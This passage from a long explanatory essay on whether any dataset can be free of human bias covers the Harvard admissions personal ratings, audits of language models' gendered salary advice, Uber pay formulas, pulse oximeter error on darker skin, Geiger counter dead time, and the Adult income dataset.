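They also compare the personal rating with Harvard's overall rating, in which officers could openly consider race. Among applicants with similar academic records, the four largest groups ranked in the same order on both ratings: African American, Hispanic, white and Asian American. This suggests that officers may have used the personal rating to help produce the racial mix they wanted. A similar analysis at the University of North Carolina found no difference between the personal ratings of Asian American and white applicants. This is useful evidence, although the two universities had different applicants and readers.

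Their broadest objection applies to employers as much as universities. If courts accept any internal rating as a legitimate variable, an institution that wants to discriminate can "simply create a rating to penalize the targeted group". An analysis that adjusts for the rating will then find no discrimination, however large the penalty. Google's job levels could be abused in the same way.

Including the rating in Arcidiacono's own model reduced the penalty from 1.02 percentage points to 0.54, which was still statistically significant. The experts' models also differed in other ways. Arcidiacono excluded athletes and the other preferred groups, who made up about 30% of the students Harvard admitted, and combined all six years in one model. Card kept those groups, analysed each year separately and added variables such as the parents' occupations. With all of Card's other choices in place, though,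 the result was significant only when the model left out the personal rating.

The penalty lowered these Asian American applicants' chances of admission by about one percentage point. Only about 5% of them got in, so removing the penalty would have raised their chances by about 19% in relative terms. The effect was almost zero for the weaker half of applicants, who had practically no chance anyway, and about 6 percentage points for the strongest tenth.

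### A second opinion from the interviewers

Harvard graduates also interviewed many applicants and gave them separate personal ratings. These ratings could be a check on the admissions officers' ratings, much as blind marks are on teachers' marks. The interviewers gave high personal ratings to Asian American and white applicants about equally often, which seems to be evidence of bias in the officers' ratings.

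But this comparison also depends on what one adjusts for. Academically stronger applicants tended to receive better personal ratings in every group, so one might have expected Asian Americans to receive the higher ratings. Card added up the ratings from teachers, school counsellors and alumni interviewers, and found that among applicants with the same academic rating, white applicants were more likely than Asian Americans to have strong totals.

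Even if every rater agreed, the ratings could still be unfair, because teachers, interviewers and admissions officers could share a stereotype. A 1990 federal investigation cleared Harvard of discrimination but found that readers described Asian American applicants as quiet or shy more often than white applicants. It also found that some of these descriptions came from interviewers, teachers or the applicants themselves.

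### What the courts decided

The district court accepted both sides' concerns, noting that analysts should generally exclude variables that race has influenced, because including them understates the effect of race, but that excluding them also discards relevant information. It therefore considered Card's model with and without the personal rating, after adjusting it, as Arcidiacono had, to let the effect of race differ for disadvantaged applicants. In both versions, being Asian American was associated with a lower chance of admission, by well under one percentage point. The difference was statistically significant only without the rating.

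The judge found that Asian Americans scored lower on the personal rating under any reasonable set of adjustments, and that nobody had fully explained why. She thought a slight implicit bias was possible, but judged it more likely that most of the difference came from weaker references or from real differences between applicants. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of the white students had very strong references, compared with about 37% of the Asian Americans. She also gave weight to admissions officers' testimony that they had not used race in the personal rating and had not seen colleagues discriminate. Their testimony is weaker evidence about unconscious bias than about deliberate discrimination, since people may not notice a bias they share.

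The court held that Harvard was not responsible for bias in letters from high schools. This is a reasonable way to decide legal fault, but any such bias would still be in the data. If teachers described equally kind students less warmly because they were Asian American, and admissions officers copied that difference into the personal rating, the rating would have label bias even though nobody at Harvard had added any.

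The court ruled for Harvard, and an appeals court upheld its findings. According to The College Fix, the appeals judges distinguished between race correlating with the rating and race influencing it, and agreed with Card that unquantifiable aspects of the essays might explain the correlation.

In June 2023 the Supreme Court reversed the decision on a separate ground. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the court applied three conditions to admissions programmes that consider race. The programmes must satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. They must not use race as a stereotype or a negative, and they must eventually end. Harvard's programme failed all three, partly because goals such as training future leaders were too vague for a court to measure.

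That ruling concerned the racial preferences that Harvard openly gave. The district court had already found that these preferences left fewer places for Asian American and white applicants. The ruling did not depend on whether readers had marked Asian Americans down for their personal qualities, so Harvard's defeat is not evidence that Arcidiacono was right to leave out the rating.

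## Salary advice from language models

A written rule set Aileen Rizo's new wage according to her old one. Past pay can also influence future pay through advice, because what people earn depends partly on what they ask for, and many now ask a chatbot how much to request. Researchers have good evidence that some models suggest lower figures to women, but much weaker evidence about why. The obvious explanation is that the models learned from records in which women earned less.

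*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports two audit experiments, totalling 86,000 queries, that compared job candidates who were identical except for gender cues. The first used 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice. The candidates stated their gender, were 35 or 45 years old, and had one of three occupations, such as marketing manager. Men got higher salary figures than women in all six combinations of age and occupation, by $2,408 on average.

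In the second experiment, only first names and matching pronouns indicated gender. The researchers sent 20,000 queries to each of four models, and all four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was $5,820 in the pooled results, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended $15,915 more for men and Llama 3.3 70B only $1,594 more.

Born and colleagues distrust the pooled figure because it depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. If all four count equally, their gaps add up to about $23,280, and Claude accounts for 68% of that. Without Claude, the average gap would be about $2,455. The pooled figure's margin of error is narrow ($5,547 to $6,092) only because there were so many queries. Asking one model 20,000 times gives a precise estimate for that model but no information about a fifth one. The researchers therefore put more weight on the direction of the gap, which was the same in all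 four models.

### Parental leave and stock options

The models also gave men and women different advice about what to negotiate besides salary. In the first experiment, standard items such as health insurance came up about equally often for both. But 80% of mentions of childcare support and 69% of mentions of parental leave were in advice to women, while 61% of mentions of stock options and other equity were in advice to men.

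In the second experiment, each model ranked the same 25 terms by priority. The odds that a model ranked parental leave higher were 2.26 times as great for women as for men. If a model put parental leave in its top ten for 30% of men, for example, that ratio would mean it did so for about 49% of women. Remote work had a similar ratio, 2.32. The models tended to rank equity (0.61), relocation assistance (0.63) and salary increases (0.75) higher for men.

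Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with the role of a caregiver or a breadwinner. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women (rank correlation −0.71). The differences therefore follow a familiar stereotype, but they might also be accurate predictions if women on average do care more about parental leave. The ratings can't show whether the predictions are accurate, because they measure what people associate with each role, not what job candidates want.

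The researchers accept that the models may be predicting real preferences, but argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about their own wishes is a form of discrimination, even if the average is right. They also cite evidence that men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms differ less when people see what those terms cost in long-term pay. A preference for flexible hours doesn't explain a lower salary target unless the advice is based on the assumption that women will accept less pay in exchange.

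### Models that did not pay women less

Other experiments have given less uniform results. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) asked four models from 2024 what opening salary to request for junior and senior jobs in Denver. It compared users who differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status, with 30 answers for each user description. The answers differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about 20. The other 289 showed no significant difference, although samples of 30 answers could easily miss a small one.

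They then combined the traits that had produced the highest and lowest averages. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. This suggests the effects add up, but the researchers had picked these traits for their extreme results, so the count is weak evidence about typical users.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, had seven models play a hiring manager and assess 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis, and its models date from 2023 and early 2024. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents on the dollar.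 It was largest in Mistral's offers in consulting, where women were offered 89 cents for each dollar offered to men.

The models favored women in hiring but offered them lower pay. If the models had simply learned a prejudice against women from employers, one would expect it to affect hiring too. The lower offers also weren't a trade-off for being hired more often, because the researchers asked about hiring and pay in separate queries.

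The effect of gender on a model's salary advice can also depend on who asks. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT about a graduate starting a job at Google. When the graduate asked, stating "he/him" instead of "she/her" raised the recommended salary by about $1,000, or 1%. When the employer asked, no version showed a significant difference between "he" and "she". The models tended to answer in steps of $5,000, so an average gap of $1,000 could mean that four women in five got the same figure as a man and the fifth got $5,000 less.

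GPT-5.2, a more recent model, came close to recommending equal salaries for women and men. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, indicated users' gender in several ways, including names, explicit statements and earlier conversations. Depending on the cue, GPT-5.2 recommended between 0.1% less and 0.7% more for women, or between $90 less and $630 more on a salary of $90,000. Two smaller, older models recommended up to 2.4% less for women with some cues and slightly more with others, so an auditor who used only one cue could have got the direction of the gap wrong.

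These prompts included the user's experience, education, city and prospective employer, while Born and colleagues deliberately gave little information in their first experiment. Gender may matter less when a model has more information, but the two teams also tested different models, so we can't tell from this comparison.

### From the answer back to the training data

Only the gender cue varies in an audit experiment, so it must cause any difference in the answers. But the experiment doesn't show why the model responds to the cue. The model's training text may contain salary records in which women earn less, and it surely also contains news reports about the pay gap, career advice aimed at women, and fiction. Born and colleagues add that the difference could come from later training, from the hidden instructions companies give their chatbots, or from the way a model picks its words. They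 say their experiments can't distinguish between these sources.

A model can recommend different salaries for two groups even when no salary records show a difference between them. Geiger and colleagues included Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, among their universities. GPT-4 recommended about $3,500 more for its graduates than for those of the University of California, San Diego. Hogwarts has no real graduates, so the model must have drawn on something other than their salaries, perhaps the school's prestige in its training text. Some of the gender gap could arise in a similar way.

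The size of the gap in recommended salaries doesn't show where it comes from either. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) compared models' recommendations with American earnings in 16 occupations. Men's and women's real median earnings differed by an average of 13%, counting gaps in either direction. The models' median recommendations were almost identical for men and women, and their mean recommendations also differed much less than real earnings. This is evidence against the models simply copying the real gap, but a model might have learned that gap and then lost most of it in later training.

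*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares hiring decisions by ten pairs of language models. One model in each pair had only learned to predict text, and the other had also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. Post-training made the advantage for female candidates about five times as large. The post-trained models also favoured Black candidates by 9%, a departure from employers' past decisions. In earlier experiments, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white candidates.

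However, the models without post-training hardly responded to qualifications either. Post-training more than tripled the weight on every qualification, so it may have changed the models' response to gender partly by making them more responsive to the whole application.

Even researchers who can read a model's training data may not find the cause of its bias by counting words. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions. The researchers asked each version for stories about workers of unstated gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the original model's after the first stage of post-training and 3.1 times after the last. The data for the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which the researchers consider too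 small a difference to explain the shift. In most of the 15 occupations they studied, the workers mentioned in that data were mainly men.

The best evidence would come from changing the data and training the model again. *Pythia* (Biderman and colleagues, 2023) swapped gendered pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of a model's training text, which reduced its gender bias on standard tests. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a general procedure. Researchers find the documents that might cause a behaviour, edit them, resume training from the same saved version of the model, and compare the result with the original.

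Researchers could make men's and women's pay equal in every training document that gives both, change nothing else, and train a model on the result. They could then train a second model on text that keeps the original amounts but has edited career advice. Both models would need the same post-training, since differences there could hide the effect of the edits. If the gap in salary advice shrank only in the first model, salary figures would be a cause of it, though not necessarily the only one. None of the experiments described above did this for pay. Outsiders can't do it for ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies don't publish the training text.

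Even a positive result would not show whether the salary records were biased. They may accurately record what employers paid, as the county's record of Rizo's old wage did.

### What unbiased advice would be

Geiger and colleagues point out that negotiation advice has no correct answer to check against, because it includes a judgement about how hard to bargain. GPT-4 recommended $22,907 more on average when the graduate asked than when the employer asked about the same person, and both recommendations may have been sensible. An auditor therefore has to decide what unbiased advice would be before calling any advice biased.

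The simplest standard is to recommend the same figure to everyone with the same qualifications. Suppose that men in a job earn $100,000 on average, equally qualified women earn $90,000, and 60% of the workers are men. The overall average is $96,000. A man who asks for that amount starts $4,000 below the average for men, and the opening figure tends to anchor the rest of the negotiation. The model could tell everyone to ask for $100,000, but that may be risky for some women.

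Another standard is what the market currently pays people like the user. If men average $100,000 and women $90,000, the model would give men and women different figures, and both would be accurate. But a woman who asks for $90,000 when her employer would have paid $100,000 loses up to $10,000. If enough women follow the advice, the average for women will stay lower, and the model will give the next woman the lower figure too. Someone also has to choose the comparison group, since the average for all women may differ from the average for women of the user's age in the same city.

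A third standard is to recommend whatever is likely to work out best, given the penalties women may face when they negotiate. Geiger and colleagues cite research suggesting that women often negotiate less aggressively because employers punish them for pushing hard. The table gives invented chances for people who have a $90,000 offer and would have to take a $70,000 job if they lost it. The last two rows are for a woman who also has an $88,000 offer.

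| Who asks for how much | Chance of getting it | Chance of losing the offer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, $95,000 | 80% | 1% | $3,800 |
| Man, $100,000 | 70% | 2% | $6,600 |
| Woman, $95,000 | 70% | 2% | $3,100 |
| Woman, $100,000 | 50% | 10% | $3,000 |
| Woman with second offer, $95,000 | 70% | 2% | $3,460 |
| Woman with second offer, $100,000 | 50% | 10% | $4,800 |

The man should ask for $100,000, and the woman without a second offer does slightly better by asking for $95,000. A model that gave each the best advice would therefore recommend $5,000 less to the woman, which an audit like the one by Born and colleagues would count as bias. Recommending the same figure to both would pass the audit but cost one of them money.

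But a model that told every woman to ask for $95,000 would cost the woman with the second offer $1,340 on average. It would also help preserve the penalty, because employers would rarely meet a woman who asked for more. The model could give better advice by asking about other offers, but the right answer would still depend on how employers treat women.

Giving men and women the same advice still depends on employers' past decisions, because the model bases its figure on the salaries employers have paid. In the example, the overall average is $96,000, but it would be $100,000 if employers had paid women as much as equally qualified men. A model that recommends $96,000 to everyone treats men and women alike, but passes part of the women's pay gap on to both.

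Using the men's average avoids this problem within a single job but not between jobs. If employers pay nurses less because most nurses are women, male nurses also earn less, so a model that bases its advice to all nurses on the men's average will repeat the low figure.

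## Earnings and measurements that no person judged

Salaries, marks and personal ratings all come from one person's assessment of another, so they can't show whether data that involved no such assessment would be free of human bias. Payments calculated by a formula, readings from a medical sensor and counts of radioactive decay are a better test of the strong thesis.

### Uber drivers and one pay formula

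In *The gender earnings gap in the gig economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues examined the earnings of more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Uber paid them by a formula that used the time and distance of each trip and ignored gender, and no manager set their pay. Men still earned about 7% more per hour than women.

Cook and colleagues attribute the entire gap to experience, location and speed. Experienced drivers earn more because they learn where to wait and which trips to turn down. Drivers with more than 2,500 trips made 14% more per hour than those with fewer than 100, and men had usually completed more trips. Men also tended to drive in better-paid areas, mostly because of where they lived and partly because of safety. The researchers found no sign that discrimination by passengers or a preference for particular hours explained the gap.

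Speed accounted for about half of the gap. This is surprising at first, because a faster driver spends fewer paid minutes on each trip. Suppose a trip takes *T* minutes and pays *A* dollars for its mileage plus *p* dollars a minute, and the driver then waits *W* unpaid minutes for the next one. Then

**pay per hour = 60 × (A + pT) / (T + W)**

Driving faster lowers *T*, which raises hourly pay if *A* is greater than *pW*. The table applies this to a 10-mile trip followed by a 10-minute wait, at two invented sets of rates.

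| Rates | Hourly pay at 30 mph | Hourly pay at 33 mph | Gain from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 a mile, $0.15 a minute | $26.00 | $27.10 | 4.2% |
| $0.50 a mile, $0.40 a minute | $26.00 | $26.13 | 0.5% |

Both sets of rates ignore gender and pay the slower driver $13 for the trip. But if men drive faster on average, the first set produces a much larger pay gap between men and women. Whoever sets the rates affects that gap, perhaps unknowingly, without judging any driver.

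The earnings data show no bias as a record of what Uber paid, but they would be a poor label for a model meant to identify good drivers. The model would learn to favour speed, which passengers may not want. This construct gap would put women at a disadvantage.

Adjusting for experience is also safer here than adjusting for job level was at Google, because a driver's experience is a count of trips, whereas a manager decided each engineer's level. But Cook and colleagues refer to "preferences and constraints" over where to work, and those constraints can include other people's behaviour. If a woman avoids a profitable district at night because passengers there harass women, her lower earnings partly reflect how people treat her, even though nobody rated her.

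Even "pay per hour" depends on someone deciding which hours count. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that working time also includes time spent logged in to the app waiting for a request. Suppose two drivers each earn £120 for 6 hours of trips, but one also waits 2 hours and the other 4. Both make £20 an hour by Uber's definition, but £15 and £12 by the tribunal's. If one group tends to wait longer, the choice of definition determines whether a pay gap appears in the data.

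Uber's formula has also become harder to inspect. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who volunteered their records. In early 2023 Uber stopped setting London fares by time and distance alone. Drivers' pay now also depends on the location, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. In the following year a few of these drivers earned more per hour, but most earned less, and inequality between them grew.

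The volunteers came through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may not be typical. Still, outsiders can't confirm that the system Binns and colleagues describe ignores who the driver is. If it estimates how likely a particular driver is to cancel, it is assessing a person.

### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip, shines light through it and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how much light the finger absorbs. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs some of the light and can make the estimate too high. The device may then show a safe figure when the patient's oxygen is dangerously low, which doctors call occult hypoxaemia. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* defines it as a true oxygen saturation below 88% when the device shows 92–96%.

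A blood sample from an artery gives the true oxygen level. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared such samples with pulse oximeter readings in two large groups of hospital patients. They found occult hypoxaemia, which is low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses, nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, cites that result but objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled readings from several makers' devices.

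Later studies mostly found a gap in the same direction, though often smaller. The adult figures below are Henry and colleagues' estimates, as reported in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*. The figures for children come from *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, and those for infants come from the review of skin pigmentation. The studies counted cases differently, so the rows are not comparable.

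| Patients | Occult hypoxaemia, Black patients | Occult hypoxaemia, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Children | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Infants | 9.2% | 7.7% |

The first section's model of a marker fits these devices well. Across 9,023 pairs of readings in the children's study, the oximeters overstated oxygen by an average of 3.5 percentage points in white patients and 4.3 in Black patients. So *h*, the error common to everyone, was about 3.5 points, and *s*, the extra shift for Black patients, was about 0.8. The random error had an SD of 5 points. These errors can be measured because a blood test gives *Q* without passing light through the skin, whereas essays have no comparable reference.

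The reference is imperfect because the two readings in a pair were typically 4 minutes apart, and a patient's oxygen level can change in that time. But the typical delay was the same for Black and white children, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

Subtracting 0.8 points from every Black patient's reading would not solve the problem. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that in American veterans' hospitals, readings for Black patients were both further off on average and less precise, and a fixed correction cannot remove the extra scatter. The error also grows as oxygen levels fall, so the right correction would vary between readings.

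That growing error matters for diagnosing sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Doctors often count a disturbance only if the oximeter shows a drop of at least 4 percentage points. If a sleeper's oxygen falls from 95% to 90%, a device that always reads 2 points high still shows the full 5-point drop. But a device that reads 1 point high at the start and 2.5 points high at the bottom shows a fall from 96% to 92.5%, which is only 3.5 points, so the event doesn't count.

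*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) covers a study by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues with results consistent with this. The share of visible airflow disturbances that met the 4-point rule was 21% lower for Black than for white participants in one group and 20% lower in another. Severity scores based on heart rate showed no comparable difference. They also predicted heart disease or death among Black participants, whereas the oxygen scores were not statistically significant predictors. The researchers had no arterial blood samples for comparison, so some of the smaller oxygen drops may have been real, but the heart-rate results make measurement error the more likely explanation.

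One remedy is a different threshold for each group. The skin pigmentation review cites a study in which an oximeter reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients, while Black patients needed a reading of 95%. Azarbarzin opposes race-based thresholds for diagnosing sleep apnoea and wants accurate devices instead. Race is also only a rough guide to skin colour, so a threshold for each race would be wrong for many individuals.

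### Whose skin the makers tested

No doctor or engineer judged these patients to be well, but people influenced the readings earlier, when they calibrated the oximeters. Manufacturers do this by comparing the light absorbed in volunteers with the oxygen levels in their blood samples. If few of the volunteers have dark skin, the resulting formula will fit light skin best.

The first reports of the problem are nearly 40 years old, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommended that makers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.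 A summary may leave out tests that the maker ran, but buyers had no way of knowing whether it did.

The FDA issued a safety warning about pulse oximeters in 2021 and held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024 (FDA, *Pulse Oximeters*). In January 2025 it published non-binding draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. The FDA wants makers to test more people and to record skin tone both by eye, on a standard colour scale, and by calculation from an instrument's measurements. Devices that perform equally well across skin tones could carry a label saying so.

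As of October 2026, the guidance was still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists the final version among the FDA's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which the agency will publish if resources permit.

How much harm the errors cause is less clear. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that occult hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that the evidence was too limited to say firmly how it affects their health.

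The oximeter is evidence both for and against the strong thesis. It shows that removing the human judge does not remove bias against a group. But the FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale may meet the new criteria, which would be impossible if every oximeter had to be biased. The objection to pooling manufacturers has the same implication, since it assumes that some designs work better than others.

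### Counting radioactive decays

A Geiger counter beside a radioactive sample produces a pulse for each decay it detects. The count has a random error with a standard deviation of about its square root, which is about 100, or 1%, for 10,000 pulses.

They have a systematic error too. After each pulse the counter briefly can't detect anything, and it misses any decay that happens in that time. If it records *m* pulses a second and each one blocks it for *τ* seconds, the rate it would have recorded without the interruptions is

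**n = m / (1 − mτ)**

A radiation counter that records 1,000 pulses a second, with a dead time of 100 microseconds after each, is blocked for a tenth of every second. The corrected rate is about 1,111 pulses a second. A statistician would call the missing 111 a bias, because dead time always makes the count too low. But the counter is measuring atoms, so *G*, the term for a person's social group, does not apply, and the error cannot reflect prejudice.

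People can still distort the results. A physicist who expects a certain half-life may look hard for faults when the result differs from that value and stop looking when it matches. Some research teams guard against this by hiding the result from themselves until they have settled how to analyse the data, much as an exam board hides candidates' names. This distortion is avoidable, and if the counter writes its pulses straight to a file, nobody's expectations affect the raw counts.

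Decay counts are therefore a counterexample to the strong thesis, at least if "human bias" means prejudice or an error that differs between groups of people. Anyone defending the thesis needs a broader definition of bias.

### Values in the choice of what to measure

Philosophers of science have given bias a broader meaning. Helen Longino argues that evidence supports a theory only together with background assumptions, and that social values can shape those assumptions without anyone noticing. Heather Douglas adds that scientists always risk being wrong, so they have to weigh how bad the consequences of each kind of mistake would be, even when they classify raw observations. Gabbrielle Johnson, who also defended the functional view of bias, extends these arguments to machine learning and denies that algorithms can be free of values.

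The oximeter illustrates Douglas's point. An alarm set at 95% catches more patients with low oxygen than one set at 92%, but it also produces more false alarms, and tired nurses may start to ignore the alarm. The better setting depends on how many false alarms are worth one patient saved, which physics can't determine. The 4-point rule for sleep apnoea and the tribunal's definition of working time involve similar choices.

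Even counts of radioactive decay begin with someone's choice of what to measure, perhaps made because a government cared about radon, a radioactive gas, in people's homes. If officials put detectors only in expensive houses, the data would misrepresent radon levels in homes across the country.

The counts for those houses could still be correct. The value-ladenness argument shows only that every dataset involves choices that reflect someone's values, not that its numbers are wrong. Whether such a choice produced bias depends on the standard used. The detector data are biased as a sample of all homes, for example, but not as a measure of the true radiation level in each house.

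### The bias paradox

The philosopher Louise Antony identified a difficulty for anyone who says that everything is biased. In the 1980s, feminist scholars documented how male dominance had distorted work in history, biology and other fields. Many of them also rejected impartiality as an ideal, arguing that everyone sees the world from a particular position. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, points out that rejecting impartiality undermines their criticism of male bias, and asks, "If we reject objectivity, how can we explain what's wrong with bias?" She calls this the bias paradox and first set it out in 1993. *The bias paradox* describes the resulting problem as a lack of principled criteria for judging beliefs across perspectives.

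Suppose someone tells St George's that its admissions program is biased, and then adds that all data and all programs are biased. The school then has no reason to scrap the program, because any replacement would be biased too. The accusation gives the school a reason to replace its program only if a different one could be less biased.

Antony responds by keeping the word "bias" but dropping the assumption that bias is bad. A bent coin is biased, and a magician can use it harmlessly, but using it in a bet with people who think it is fair is cheating. Like Johnson, she argues that people need bias to learn from incomplete evidence and would know less without it. Children master their language by about age four from limited examples, which suggests that they are born inclined to consider only some of the possible grammars.

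On her account, the same mental habits can produce good or bad biases, depending on the environment in which people use them. Generalising from what we see works well enough for most things, but it misleads us about social groups if injustice has shaped what there is to see.

Her point about true generalisations applies to the Uber study. She says that "Women want to be mothers" may be accurate as a statistic, but that using it to explain why few women are scientists suggests the preference is fixed and hides the conditions that make women choose between children and a career. It may also be true that female drivers earn less because they avoid certain areas. But someone who ends the explanation there implies that avoiding those areas is just what women are like, and ignores the conditions women face there.

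Antony still keeps a form of objectivity. She thinks inquirers should have no stake in how their inquiry turns out, so tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking and health. Longino wants researchers to have diverse beliefs as a protection against error, whereas Antony wants them to have diverse interests. By Antony's standard, the regulation of oximeters has a weakness, because the companies that sell them also provide the test data.

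Her solution is limited in practice because we can't always check whether a bias leads to the truth in its environment, and so can't always tell a good bias from a bad one. Doctors can compare an oximeter with an arterial blood sample, but there is no such test for an examiner's feeling that an essay is "well argued". Disinterested examiners would help, but the minority of Finnish teachers who marked immigrants down had no obvious stake in the results.

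### What survives of the strong thesis

Taken literally, the thesis is false. Decay counts contain no judgement of people, and Uber's old formula paid men and women by the same rule. The oximeter shows that a group error can arise without any judge, though not that one must.

The claim that no dataset is free of human bias holds for every dataset only if it means that people chose what to measure and how. Such choices, like a per-mile rate or a group of test volunteers, can put one group at a disadvantage. But since people made choices like these for every dataset, that fact alone is no reason to trust one dataset less than another until someone shows what a particular choice did.

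The claim that salaries, grades and admissions ratings cannot be free of bias is too strong, but the claim that nobody can fully verify that they are free of it is well supported. Most of the available checks on merit, understanding or promise depend on other people's opinions or on outcomes that other people influenced. A group of markers might treat everyone alike, but nobody could prove it the way a blood sample can prove an oximeter right.

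## What an unbiased version of these records would be

To replace a biased salary file with an unbiased one, someone would have to decide what to write in every row, and nobody could check their work without first agreeing on what the numbers should describe. The Adult income file is a good one to try this on because researchers have used it for years to test methods of making models fairer.

### The Adult file and its $50,000 line

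The Adult dataset describes 48,842 people who answered the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey in March 1994. Each row lists 14 facts about one person, including age, education, occupation, sex and race, and a label showing whether their income was above $50,000 a year. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the file to a public repository in 1996 as test material for machine learning. The paper calls the prediction task contrived because guessing incomes from such facts has little social use.

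The $50,000 line was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Retiring Adult* that about 24% of people overall were above the line, compared with about 12% of Black people and 11% of women.

A high income threshold makes models look unusually accurate for the groups that earn least. A standard model trained on Adult classifies 85% of people correctly overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Predicting that nobody earns more than the threshold would be correct for 76%, 88% and 89% of them, respectively. The trained model improves on that by about 9 percentage points overall, but by less than 4 for Black people or for women.

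Ding and colleagues rebuilt the file from the original survey records, with incomes in dollars, and varied the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each cut-off they trained a model and applied three methods of enforcing demographic parity, which requires the model to predict a high income for the same share of each group. Enforcing it reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. With a cut-off of $1 million, a model could predict a low income for everyone, which would treat all groups alike and hardly ever be wrong, but at the median the same prediction would be wrong half the time. More than 300 papers on fairness had used Adult by 2021, and any that measured the loss of accuracy from enforcing fairness at the usual cut-off probably underestimated it.

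As a replacement, Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome from a larger census survey, with 1,664,500 people in its 2018 edition. It keeps the $50,000 line by default but lets researchers choose others. The loss of accuracy from enforcing fairness varied here too. One method of enforcing parity between racial groups reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Newer, more plentiful data did not make the models' errors more equal. In the 1994 data, a model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones, a gap of 11.5 points. In the 2018 data, the gap was 14.8 points.

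Researchers still use Adult. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 48 studies, more than any other dataset. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026) uses Adult and the census income data in ACSIncome to test models designed to work on many tables. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also uses both datasets, but moves the income cutoff in ACSIncome to the median, $38,000.

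A result from one dataset may not hold for another. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods for reducing unfairness on 44 datasets, covering 136 combinations of dataset and protected group. No method was consistently the best, and many of the changes the methods produced were tiny.

None of this work requires defining what an unbiased version of the Adult dataset would contain. At least four standards could define one: an accurate record of what people were paid, an accurate measure of their skill, what they would have been paid without discrimination, or equal distributions across groups.

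### A faithful record of what was paid

If a woman earned $40,000 but told the interviewer that she had earned $39,000, a file that is unbiased under the faithful-record standard would record $40,000.

Correcting Adult to this standard would mean replacing people's answers with payroll or tax records. Fabris and colleagues note that people tend to underreport their income, that about 7% of the rows have missing values, and that the file caps capital gains at $99,999 to protect people's identities. The yes/no income label should be dropped too, since it puts $51,000 and $500,000 in the same category.

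The label can also turn an error that is the same for everyone into a difference between groups. If everybody reported 5% less than they earned, anyone who earned between $50,000 and about $52,600 would get the wrong label. Men probably outnumber women in that range, so more men than women would be mislabelled.

An accurate record of pay requires the least knowledge of the four standards, because the payments happened and somebody usually wrote them down, though tax records would miss some cash wages. It suits a lender who wants to know what applicants can repay. But even a perfect record reflects whatever pay decisions employers made, as Fresno County's accurate record of Aileen Rizo's old wage did. An employer who trained a hiring model on it would be treating past pay as a measure of ability.

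### A faithful measure of skill

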